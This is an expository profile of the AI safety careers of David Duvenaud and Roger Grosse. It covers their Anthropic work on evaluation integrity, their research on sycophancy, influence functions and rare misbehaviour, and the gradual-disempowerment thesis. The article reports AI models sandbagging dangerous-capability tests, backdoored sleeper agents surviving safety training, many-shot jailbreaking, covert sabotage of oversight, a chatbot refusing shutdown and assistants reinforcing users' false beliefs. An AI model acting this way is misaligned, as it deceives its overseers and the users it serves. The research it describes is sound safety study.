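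He was a little ashamed of that. In his safety projects, he and his collaborators would usually identify a problem, demonstrate it in a toy world, decide that the point was too obvious to publish and give up. Then someone else would publish the same paper, and it would turn out to be useful. One example he gave was about working out what people want from what they do. A program that assumes everyone acts on purpose will conclude that a distracted driver wanted to crash, so the program also has to model people's mistakes. He wished he had finished some of these papers.

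He was drawn to the field partly by the people in it, whose honesty with themselves impressed him. He also shared their main worry, that machines could make themselves more powerful in a runaway process, but he told Gates that he was just as worried about ordinary institutions. He expected most people to lose their economic usefulness and then their influence, an idea he later developed with others as gradual disempowerment. He guessed that expensive AI systems would match people at some intellectual work, such as law, in five or ten years, and that everything would change very quickly five or ten years after that. These were the dates he thought most likely, but he thought it could well take a decade or two longer.

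Duvenaud was also pessimistic about alignment research. A system meant to serve people can observe only what they say and do, not what they want, and people may be consistently wrong about what they want or unable to put it into words. He saw no way around this problem and called practical alignment work "doomed", though he also called it about the best thing he could imagine anyone doing. He found experiments on real language models the least unsatisfying approach, and the first company he named as running them was Anthropic, which he joined sixteen months later.

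By his own later account, he had already switched when he gave that interview. According to *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), Toronto Life's profile of Geoffrey Hinton, he had begun specialising in AI safety two years earlier, which would be around the end of 2021. He had feared that it would hurt his students' chances of being hired, and his own prospects if he came across as "some sort of end-of-the-world street-corner guy".

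In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter proposing a six-month pause in advanced AI research. Thousands of people signed it. Duvenaud discussed the letter on CBC Radio on 31 March and on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 3 April. He found the number of researchers who signed such letters heartening, but complained to Toronto Life that critics kept dismissing them as weird nerds.

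*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and Duvenaud, addresses part of the problem of how an outsider could check that companies obey rules about training AI. Its protocol lets a developer convince an inspector that a particular set of data produced a network's final weights. The inspector examines checkpoints, the copies of the weights that the developer saves during training. Repeating the whole training run would take a lot of computation, so the researchers looked for more efficient tests, which caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat in their experiments. The protocol works only if the company agrees, or is forced, to hand over the checkpoints.

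### Grosse and the distance to the danger

Grosse gave his reasons in a short statement for the Future of Life Institute around September 2021. He wrote that humanity had built dangerous technologies before, but none that deliberately pursued long-term goals that might conflict with humanity's. He expected people to build machines smarter than themselves within the next few decades, and thought the only hope of a good outcome was to prepare well in advance. He intended to work on safety as much as he could while keeping up the quality of his research.

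Grosse's current and planned projects were closer to his existing expertise than Duvenaud's abandoned papers had been. He wanted better tools for understanding neural networks. He also wanted to understand scaling laws better, the regular relationships between a network's size and its performance, because they help to forecast AI progress. He wanted to know when training produces a mesa-optimiser, a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may not be the goal its developers trained it for. He was already working on prover-verifier games, which are meant to make a network give answers that others can easily check.

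He developed these games with his student Cem Anil, Guodong Zhang of the noisy K-FAC paper, and Yuhuai Wu. Each game has two networks, a trusted verifier that tries to answer a question correctly and a more powerful prover. The prover is untrustworthy because it argues for one particular answer whether or not that answer is right.

Suppose the question is whether a sudoku grid has a solution, half the grids do, and the prover always argues for yes. A verifier that always believes the prover will be wrong half the time. If it instead says yes only when it sees a valid completed grid, it can be right every time, because the prover can supply such a grid only when one exists. The prover's best move is then to send the solution whenever there is one. Neither network can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so this is an equilibrium of the game, and the networks have in effect learned a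 proof system.

The four researchers analysed versions of the game in which the networks move at the same time and versions in which they take turns, and proved that only some have the right equilibria. In tests on two algorithmic tasks, the verifier learned to get reliable information from the prover. This held even when the researchers froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages purely to convince it. These tasks are small and well defined, though, and it is much less clear what would serve as the completed grid if the question were whether an AI's plan is safe.

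Grosse told the University of Toronto Magazine in 2024 that he had followed the debate about AI risk for a long time. He had "sort of bought into the arguments" that very powerful AI would probably end badly, but had thought it was far away. He said that in 2019 he would have called deep learning amazing in many ways but incapable of reasoning. By 2024 he thought it made sense to say that a model reasons if it works through a problem step by step, as a person would. The statement from 2021 supports his account, since "the next few decades" implies a fairly distant timeline. His view of the arguments had changed little, but the technology had advanced faster than he expected.

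In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it wanted to be human and was afraid of being shut down. Grosse did not believe that it was conscious or afraid, and thought that it might be imitating something in its training data, such as science fiction about conscious machines. He would be much more concerned if some part of the training had rewarded self-preservation. A reader cannot tell from the conversation which explanation is right, and Grosse's work on influence functions is partly an attempt to find out.

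Toronto Life also reported that Grosse urged Hinton to speak up about his own concerns. Hinton did so in May 2023, when he left Google. In these accounts, neither Grosse nor Duvenaud names the other as a reason for changing direction.

### Two posts at Anthropic

Duvenaud worked at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024, on what he calls an extended sabbatical. His advisory roles at Cohere, which develops language models, and the investment firm Radical Ventures ended the month he joined. He led Alignment Evaluations, a team of five that designed and built tests to fulfil some of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

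The policy is a set of published commitments on the tests and safeguards Anthropic's models need as they grow more capable. Grosse described a scheme of this kind, without naming the policy, on the University of Toronto's AI podcast *What Now?*. He said that as models reach higher levels of capability, new requirements apply, both to keep the models secure from bad actors and to ensure they won't intentionally carry out harmful plans. He called doing AI research while investigating its safety a "difficult needle to thread".

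Duvenaud's team was responsible for the commitments on what he calls evaluation integrity. The requirements depend on test results, so they work only if the tests are reliable. For example, a company might promise tighter security once a model can do some dangerous task. A model that recognised the test and failed it on purpose would never trigger the promise, and the company would go on believing that the model was harmless. Someone therefore has to check whether models could undermine the tests in this or other ways.

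In a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Duvenaud said that companies' safety commitments address acute catastrophes but not slower harms to society, such as those that might follow if everyone had an AI girlfriend or boyfriend. He said a single company could not deal with these slower harms.

Grosse probably joined Anthropic in 2023. According to an undated University of Toronto podcast page, he joined the technical staff of its alignment team during a sabbatical "last year". The page describes work by the other guest as having ended in 2023, so it probably dates from 2024. He was certainly at Anthropic by the end of 2023, when Toronto Life named it as his employer.

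Grosse then stayed on at Anthropic. In 2024 Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, made him a senior fellow of its AI2050 programme and listed him as a Toronto professor and a member of Anthropic's technical staff. He still lists both posts, and his work at Anthropic is on training data attribution. The Vector Institute describes him as on leave. He now says that making AI robustly aligned with human values seems to be the most important thing to work on, given how fast AI is progressing.

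His fellowship project is about safety cases, the arguments a developer would use to show that a powerful system is safe. It addresses two problems for which he thinks the necessary algorithms do not exist. One is determining which of a model's properties have changed during a stage of training. The other is finding very rare behaviours, such as carrying out a malign plan, or at least putting an upper limit on their probability.

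Ordinary testing is poor at detecting rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of catching it. Over a billion conversations with the public, the same model would misbehave about a thousand times.

Anil also went to Anthropic. He is a research scientist on the Alignment Science team, where he studies how language models generalise and tries to forecast when dangerous capabilities will appear.

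### Telling people what they want to hear

In 2022 Duvenaud complained that an AI system can learn only from what people say they want. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* investigates one way this goes wrong. Duvenaud wrote the paper with Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, but not Grosse, and it appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024.

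Sycophancy here means giving answers that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. Developers usually fine-tune an assistant with human feedback. People compare its answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement, even if the assistant has no intention to flatter anyone.

Sharma and colleagues tested five leading assistants of the time on four kinds of task that required free-form text, and all five were consistently sycophantic across them. The researchers also examined human preference judgements and concluded that these probably caused part of the problem by favouring sycophantic answers. Their caution is reasonable, because assistants also learn from a lot of human writing before anyone rates their answers. But the finding makes an easy fix less likely, because collecting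 more of the same feedback would repeat the error.

Sharma and Duvenaud have since found a related pattern in ordinary use. With Miles McCain and Raymond Douglas, they analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how assistants affect people's autonomy. Severe risks appeared in under 0.1% of the conversations but were much more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. In some conversations Claude reinforced conspiracy theories, and in others it wrote personal messages that people sent word for word.

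Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. This is a correlation, and the study covers more than sycophancy, so it doesn't show that the earlier problem has persisted unchanged. It does suggest that training models simply to raise user ratings would be risky.

### The papers they share

Duvenaud, Grosse and Anil all appear in the bylines of three safety papers from this period. The teams were far larger than those in Toronto, so a shared byline is weaker evidence that Duvenaud and Grosse worked closely together than it was in 2013.

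Evan Hubinger led the 39-author *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which found that standard safety training can fail to remove deceptive behaviour that researchers deliberately built into a model, and can give a false impression of safety. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), with Anil as first author and Grosse and Duvenaud as the last two, showed that leading models' ability to read very long inputs had created a new weakness in their safeguards. In *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), Joe Benton and colleagues tested whether models could covertly undermine human oversight. They concluded that minimal precautions were enough for the Claude models of the time, but that stronger precautions would probably be necessary soon.

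The last of these papers is the closest to Duvenaud's job at Anthropic. The abilities it covers include sabotaging tests of a model's own dangerous capabilities. Duvenaud is the final author, who in machine learning is often the senior researcher.

### Chairs in Toronto

In 2024, while both were working at Anthropic, the University of Toronto appointed them to five-year terms as Schwartz Reisman Chairs in Technology and Society. The chairs belong to an institute that the university created to study the effects of AI and other technologies on society, after a 2019 gift from the business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman.

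They gave different accounts of what a university can add. In the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, Grosse said academics can ask more fundamental questions and do forward-looking research that may not be on any one company's "critical path" but would help safety efforts at many organisations. Duvenaud wanted the institute to be a "centre of gravity" that would host visitors and bring in lawyers, economists and others, so that its members would have the knowledge and credibility to help governments when decisions came up.

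Duvenaud left Anthropic that October. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that tenure had done exactly what it is supposed to do, by letting him pursue a direction that most people disagreed with and in which he had no particular expertise. Most of the colleagues who thought AGI was possible and perhaps near, including Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, had gone to AI companies. He thought those still doing machine learning at the university were too quick to dismiss the idea.

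## Training data and human power: their separate work since 2024

After Duvenaud left Anthropic in October 2024, his work and Grosse's hardly overlapped. Grosse kept working on training data attribution, the task of estimating which training examples caused a given model behaviour. Duvenaud turned to the possibility that people could lose control of their future even if AI companies solve alignment.

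### The influence function

If a chatbot objects to being shut down, someone might suspect that a novel in its training data is responsible. They could test this by removing the novel and retraining the model, but each suspected text would require a full training run. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining, by calculating how the model's behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more weight.

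Write θ for the model's weights, L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z, and f(θ) for the behaviour to explain, such as the log-probability of the chatbot's reply. Training minimises the average loss J(θ). If one example z_m gets a small extra weight ε, the best weights satisfy

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z_m, θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H dθ/dε = −∇L(z_m, θ). Here H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the loss curves. The chain rule then gives the influence of z_m on f:

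influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ)

The training gradient on the right represents how the example pushes the weights. Multiplying it by the inverse curvature matrix gives a change in the weights, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it curves sharply. The query gradient on the left converts this into a change in behaviour. Dividing by N gives the estimated effect of adding one more copy of the example to a training set of N examples.

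The simplest case is a model whose single weight estimates the average of 100 numbers, with loss ½(θ − z)². The curvature is 1. If the average is 5, a new number of 15 has a training gradient of −10, so the formula predicts that adding it will raise the estimate by 10/100, or 0.1. The actual rise is 0.099.

For a large model, H is too big to write down. It has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 52 billion weights has an H with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Earlier researchers approximated the product of H⁻¹ and a vector step by step. This could take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and the largest models anyone had analysed had 300 million parameters.

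In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used a variant of K-FAC, a curvature approximation that Martens and Grosse had designed to speed up training. They first replaced the Hessian H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to H that has no negative curvature, and λ is a small positive constant that ensures the inverse exists. For language models, G equals the Fisher matrix, which K-FAC approximates using two smaller matrices for each layer.

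The two factors define a set of directions in the space of weights. K-FAC gets the curvature along each direction by multiplying one number from each factor, so in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, 2,000 numbers determine a million curvatures. The variant, EK-FAC, keeps the directions but measures each of the million curvatures separately. To apply the inverse, one rotates a vector into these directions, divides each coordinate by its curvature plus λ, and rotates back. Finding the directions and curvatures takes a lot of computation, but it is done only once per model, regardless of the number of queries.

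Finding the most influential training text still requires computing a gradient for every candidate. Grosse's team narrowed the candidates with a keyword filter and reused each gradient for dozens of queries. *LoRIF* (2026) still treats computing these gradients as a separate bottleneck for large datasets.

### Why a chatbot might object to being shut down

In one of the team's queries, an assistant refuses to consent to a shutdown and writes that it enjoys living and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the twenty most influential texts shared short phrases with this conversation but had little to do with its meaning. One was about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts shared few words with the conversation but were related in theme. The most influential was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's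 crew must leave the computer Hal behind, and another described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

Grosse and colleagues found that larger models also generalised more abstractly in mathematics, programming and across languages. Influence was spread over many training texts, so typical behaviour did not come from memorising a handful of them. Surprisingly, a training text had almost no influence if the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the prompt, even when it contained the same information.

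The team concluded that this kind of role-playing was probably imitation and not sophisticated planning. This fits Grosse's guess about the Bing chatbot. But the calculation could not have detected what would worry him most, a preference for survival that fine-tuning had rewarded, because it covered only the pretrained model and not the fine-tuned assistant. Anthropic wrote at the time that it was even more excited about extending the method to fine-tuning. The researchers had also searched only a fraction of the training data and left out the weights of the attention layers.

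### How far to trust the estimates

The derivation assumes that training ends at a single best solution. Large networks have many, as the work on warm starts had shown, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. In that case the formula estimates how the weights would move if the loss on z_m changed while the weights and the network's outputs stayed close to their current values. EK-FAC estimated this local change about as accurately as the older, slower method. Grosse's team did not test whether the local change matches the effect of real training.

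Outside researchers Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence estimates performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

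Grosse's university group then tested how well each method's estimates ranked the outcomes of actual retraining on altered data (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*). EK-FAC's rankings correlated only modestly with the true ones.

Their remedy, ASTRA, uses the series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which also works for matrices. For a = 0.5, ten terms give 1.998, close to the correct 2. For a = 0.01, getting within 1% of the answer takes about 460 terms, so the series converges slowly in directions with little curvature. Wang and colleagues found that good estimates depend on those directions. ASTRA first divides by EK-FAC's curvatures, which brings the values closer to 1. Its first step gives the EK-FAC answer, and a few hundred more steps improve it.

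The correlation rose to around 0.5 in many settings, and often to 0.6 when Wang and colleagues averaged estimates over several separately trained networks. For a convolutional network, a type used for images, the correlation rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA and averaging. A rank correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ranks. Estimates this accurate are good enough for choosing which texts to investigate, but they are weak evidence that any one text caused a behaviour.

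Averaging helps because training is random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, including Grosse, proposed predicting how an example changes the whole distribution of possible models in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025). In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another barely changed the average but made the predictions far more uncertain, which a method based on averages would miss. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate differentiating through a long training run, a technique Duvenaud used to tune hyperparameters in 2015. The proof doesn't require a single best solution, so it helps explain why influence functions work at all on neural networks.

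Other researchers are trying to avoid the inverse Hessian. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces it with random sampling around the trained weights, matches the accuracy of the best classical methods and scales better to large models. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) object that influence functions require a lot of computation and depend on single test examples. Their shortcuts run more than 20 times faster and remain competitive when the training and test material are similar.

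### Rare behaviour and unwanted knowledge

Attribution is one of four problems that Grosse lists on his current web page. The others are how to assure the safety of systems capable of strategic deception, how to get reliable information from models that people don't fully trust, and how to remove dangerous information from a trained model efficiently. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) addresses the last of these with the same curvature matrix that influence functions use.

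Grosse's AI2050 fellowship, which is partly about very rare misbehaviour, helped to fund *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025). The paper's method trains a second model to steer sampling towards bad outputs that ordinary sampling would seldom produce, then trains the main model to make those outputs less likely. In a proof of concept, this gave a better trade-off between average performance and the probability of bad outputs than other reinforcement learning methods. The method lowers that probability but doesn't guarantee an upper limit on it, which a safety case might need. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses statistics to forecast rarer failures from the most dangerous prompts in a test.

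### Losing control without a takeover

All of this work assumes that the danger comes from a model with the wrong properties. Three months after Duvenaud left Anthropic, he and five co-authors described a danger that would remain even if every model did what its operator wanted. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), they argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people's work and thought, so they cannot neglect people too badly. Duvenaud and his co-authors think this need is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

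The argument starts with the economy. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep employing or consulting people lose to those that don't. Most people then lose their income, and with it their influence over what the economy produces. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues plot, wages rise during early automation but collapse before it is complete. People might still live well on welfare payments or investments while their share of economic power shrank. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

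Economists might reply that there is always more useful work to do, so people could always find jobs at some wage. Duvenaud accepted this in principle when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, but thought people could become more trouble than they were worth. He pointed out that employers don't want to hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour.

States would also need people less. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, and even dictators need soldiers and police officers, who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which has less reason to listen to its citizens. Automated security forces would remove the remaining check. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has large oil revenues and is a democracy, so a state's dependence on taxpayers cannot be the only thing that protects its citizens.

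The argument about culture, which Duvenaud credits mainly to Jan Kulveit, is more speculative. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them have tended to disappear along with those people. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could keep harmful ones going even if no people held them. One of the paper's examples is "Sydney", the volatile personality that Bing's chatbot showed in 2023. Users posted its conversations, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. Grosse had wondered which texts produced Sydney's behaviour in the first place.

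Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy state to rescue people from a bad economy could just move the problem. If the government distributes the wealth that AI creates, citizens depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They suggest measuring it first, for example by tracking AI's share of national output and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

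### Would loyal AIs solve the problem?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that if people had AIs that were truly aligned with them, those AIs would see the danger coming and help them avoid it. For instance, everyone might prefer that no firm abandon human oversight, and good AI negotiators could arrange and enforce such an agreement. Duvenaud called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed.

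Duvenaud conceded that this could be enough if coordination is easy. If it is hard, people could see the danger and still fail to avoid it. He gave the example of several states in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might rush to make binding threats and refuse any deal that could weaken their side later. He does not know whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, and he regards this as the central question.

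He also told 80,000 Hours that governments may not let citizens have fully loyal AIs. Most people agree that an AI should not help anyone build a bomb, but a government might also forbid it to organise an effective protest, and keep the unrestricted version for itself. This is the stronger reply because it does not depend on brilliant negotiators failing, but it drops the objection's premise that people have AIs aligned with them.

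*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. Duvenaud accepts that faster change would be a good objection to the scenario, and he thinks the most likely course is a period of gradual weakening followed by something quick, such as a coup. In that case, the slow process would matter because it removed people's means of resisting.

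Others have asked whether sharing the future with AIs would be so bad if people came to value them. Duvenaud replied that people can make any takeover desirable by deciding to care about the winner. He worries more about whether the winner will care about people.

### 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which Duvenaud co-wrote, looked for a smaller-scale loss of control in ordinary conversations with Claude. Under its definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it gives them false beliefs, leads them to value judgements that are not really their own, or leads them to act against their values. Sharma ran the experiments, and Duvenaud and Douglas supervised.

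The data came from one week of Claude conversations in December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A larger model graded the harm in the rest from none to severe, and software grouped summaries of similar cases so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats. Since they could rarely tell someone's true values from a transcript, the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They counted harm as actual only when there were signs of it, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

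| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs of actions against the user's values | 0.018% |
| Severely vulnerable user | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, software development | under 1% |

At the first rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 cases. The most common cause was agreement with what the user already believed, and outright invention was rare.

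These rates are rough. The grading model came within one level of human graders over 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The counts of actual harm would not include users who never returned to express regret. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the same people would have got better advice from a friend.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues could not rule out a change in who was leaving ratings. Users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, while those who had acted against their values gave ratings well below average. Users apparently object to harm that they notice, so a company that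 trained on these ratings could reduce the actions users regret without reducing their false beliefs.

None of this tests the larger thesis about gradual disempowerment. A well-informed person who acts on her own values can still lose her job and her political influence, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the effects they measured. They suggest the two could be linked because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while expressing human values less faithfully.

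### Posts and views in late 2026

In November 2026, MATS, a programme that pairs trainee safety researchers with mentors, still listed Grosse at both Toronto and Anthropic. He offers trainees projects on improving attribution or applying it to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Duvenaud is an associate professor of computer science and statistics at Toronto. According to MATS, he works mainly on "civilizational alignment", or how to keep states and institutions serving people once AI can do roughly any intellectual task. He also co-chairs the Schwartz Reisman Institute and is a director of the AI Safety Foundation. LawZero, the nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, lists him on its team pages.

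Their views on technical alignment are closer than their topics suggest. Grosse considers it the most important thing to work on, but does not necessarily think it would be sufficient. Duvenaud thinks it might not be sufficient, but he still calls the risk of a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it can seize control, "under-funded in absolute terms". He admits that gradual disempowerment is "much less shovel-ready" as a field, whereas Grosse can offer his trainees projects that are ready to start.

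Duvenaud is more openly critical of the companies. Over two years he asked many people at the major AI companies, including founders, what a good future after AGI would look like. He found almost no plan beyond solving alignment and avoiding an arms race. The closest was a checklist by Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of the 2023 influence study, and Duvenaud complained that it barely mentioned power, the state or the role of people. He also expects competition to undermine safety work, because a company whose model is safe only with expensive precautions will be tempted to drop them when rivals are about to release something similar. He values sabotage tests partly because they can identify the cheapest precautions that work.

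Grosse has stayed at a company, and one advantage is access to models and data. His 2023 study needed a 52-billion-parameter model and the text used to train it. Duvenaud's conversation study also depended on Anthropic for its data and lead author. Universities have contributed a different kind of evidence. Grosse's academic group and a colleague in Tübingen compared EK-FAC with real retraining and reported only modest agreement.
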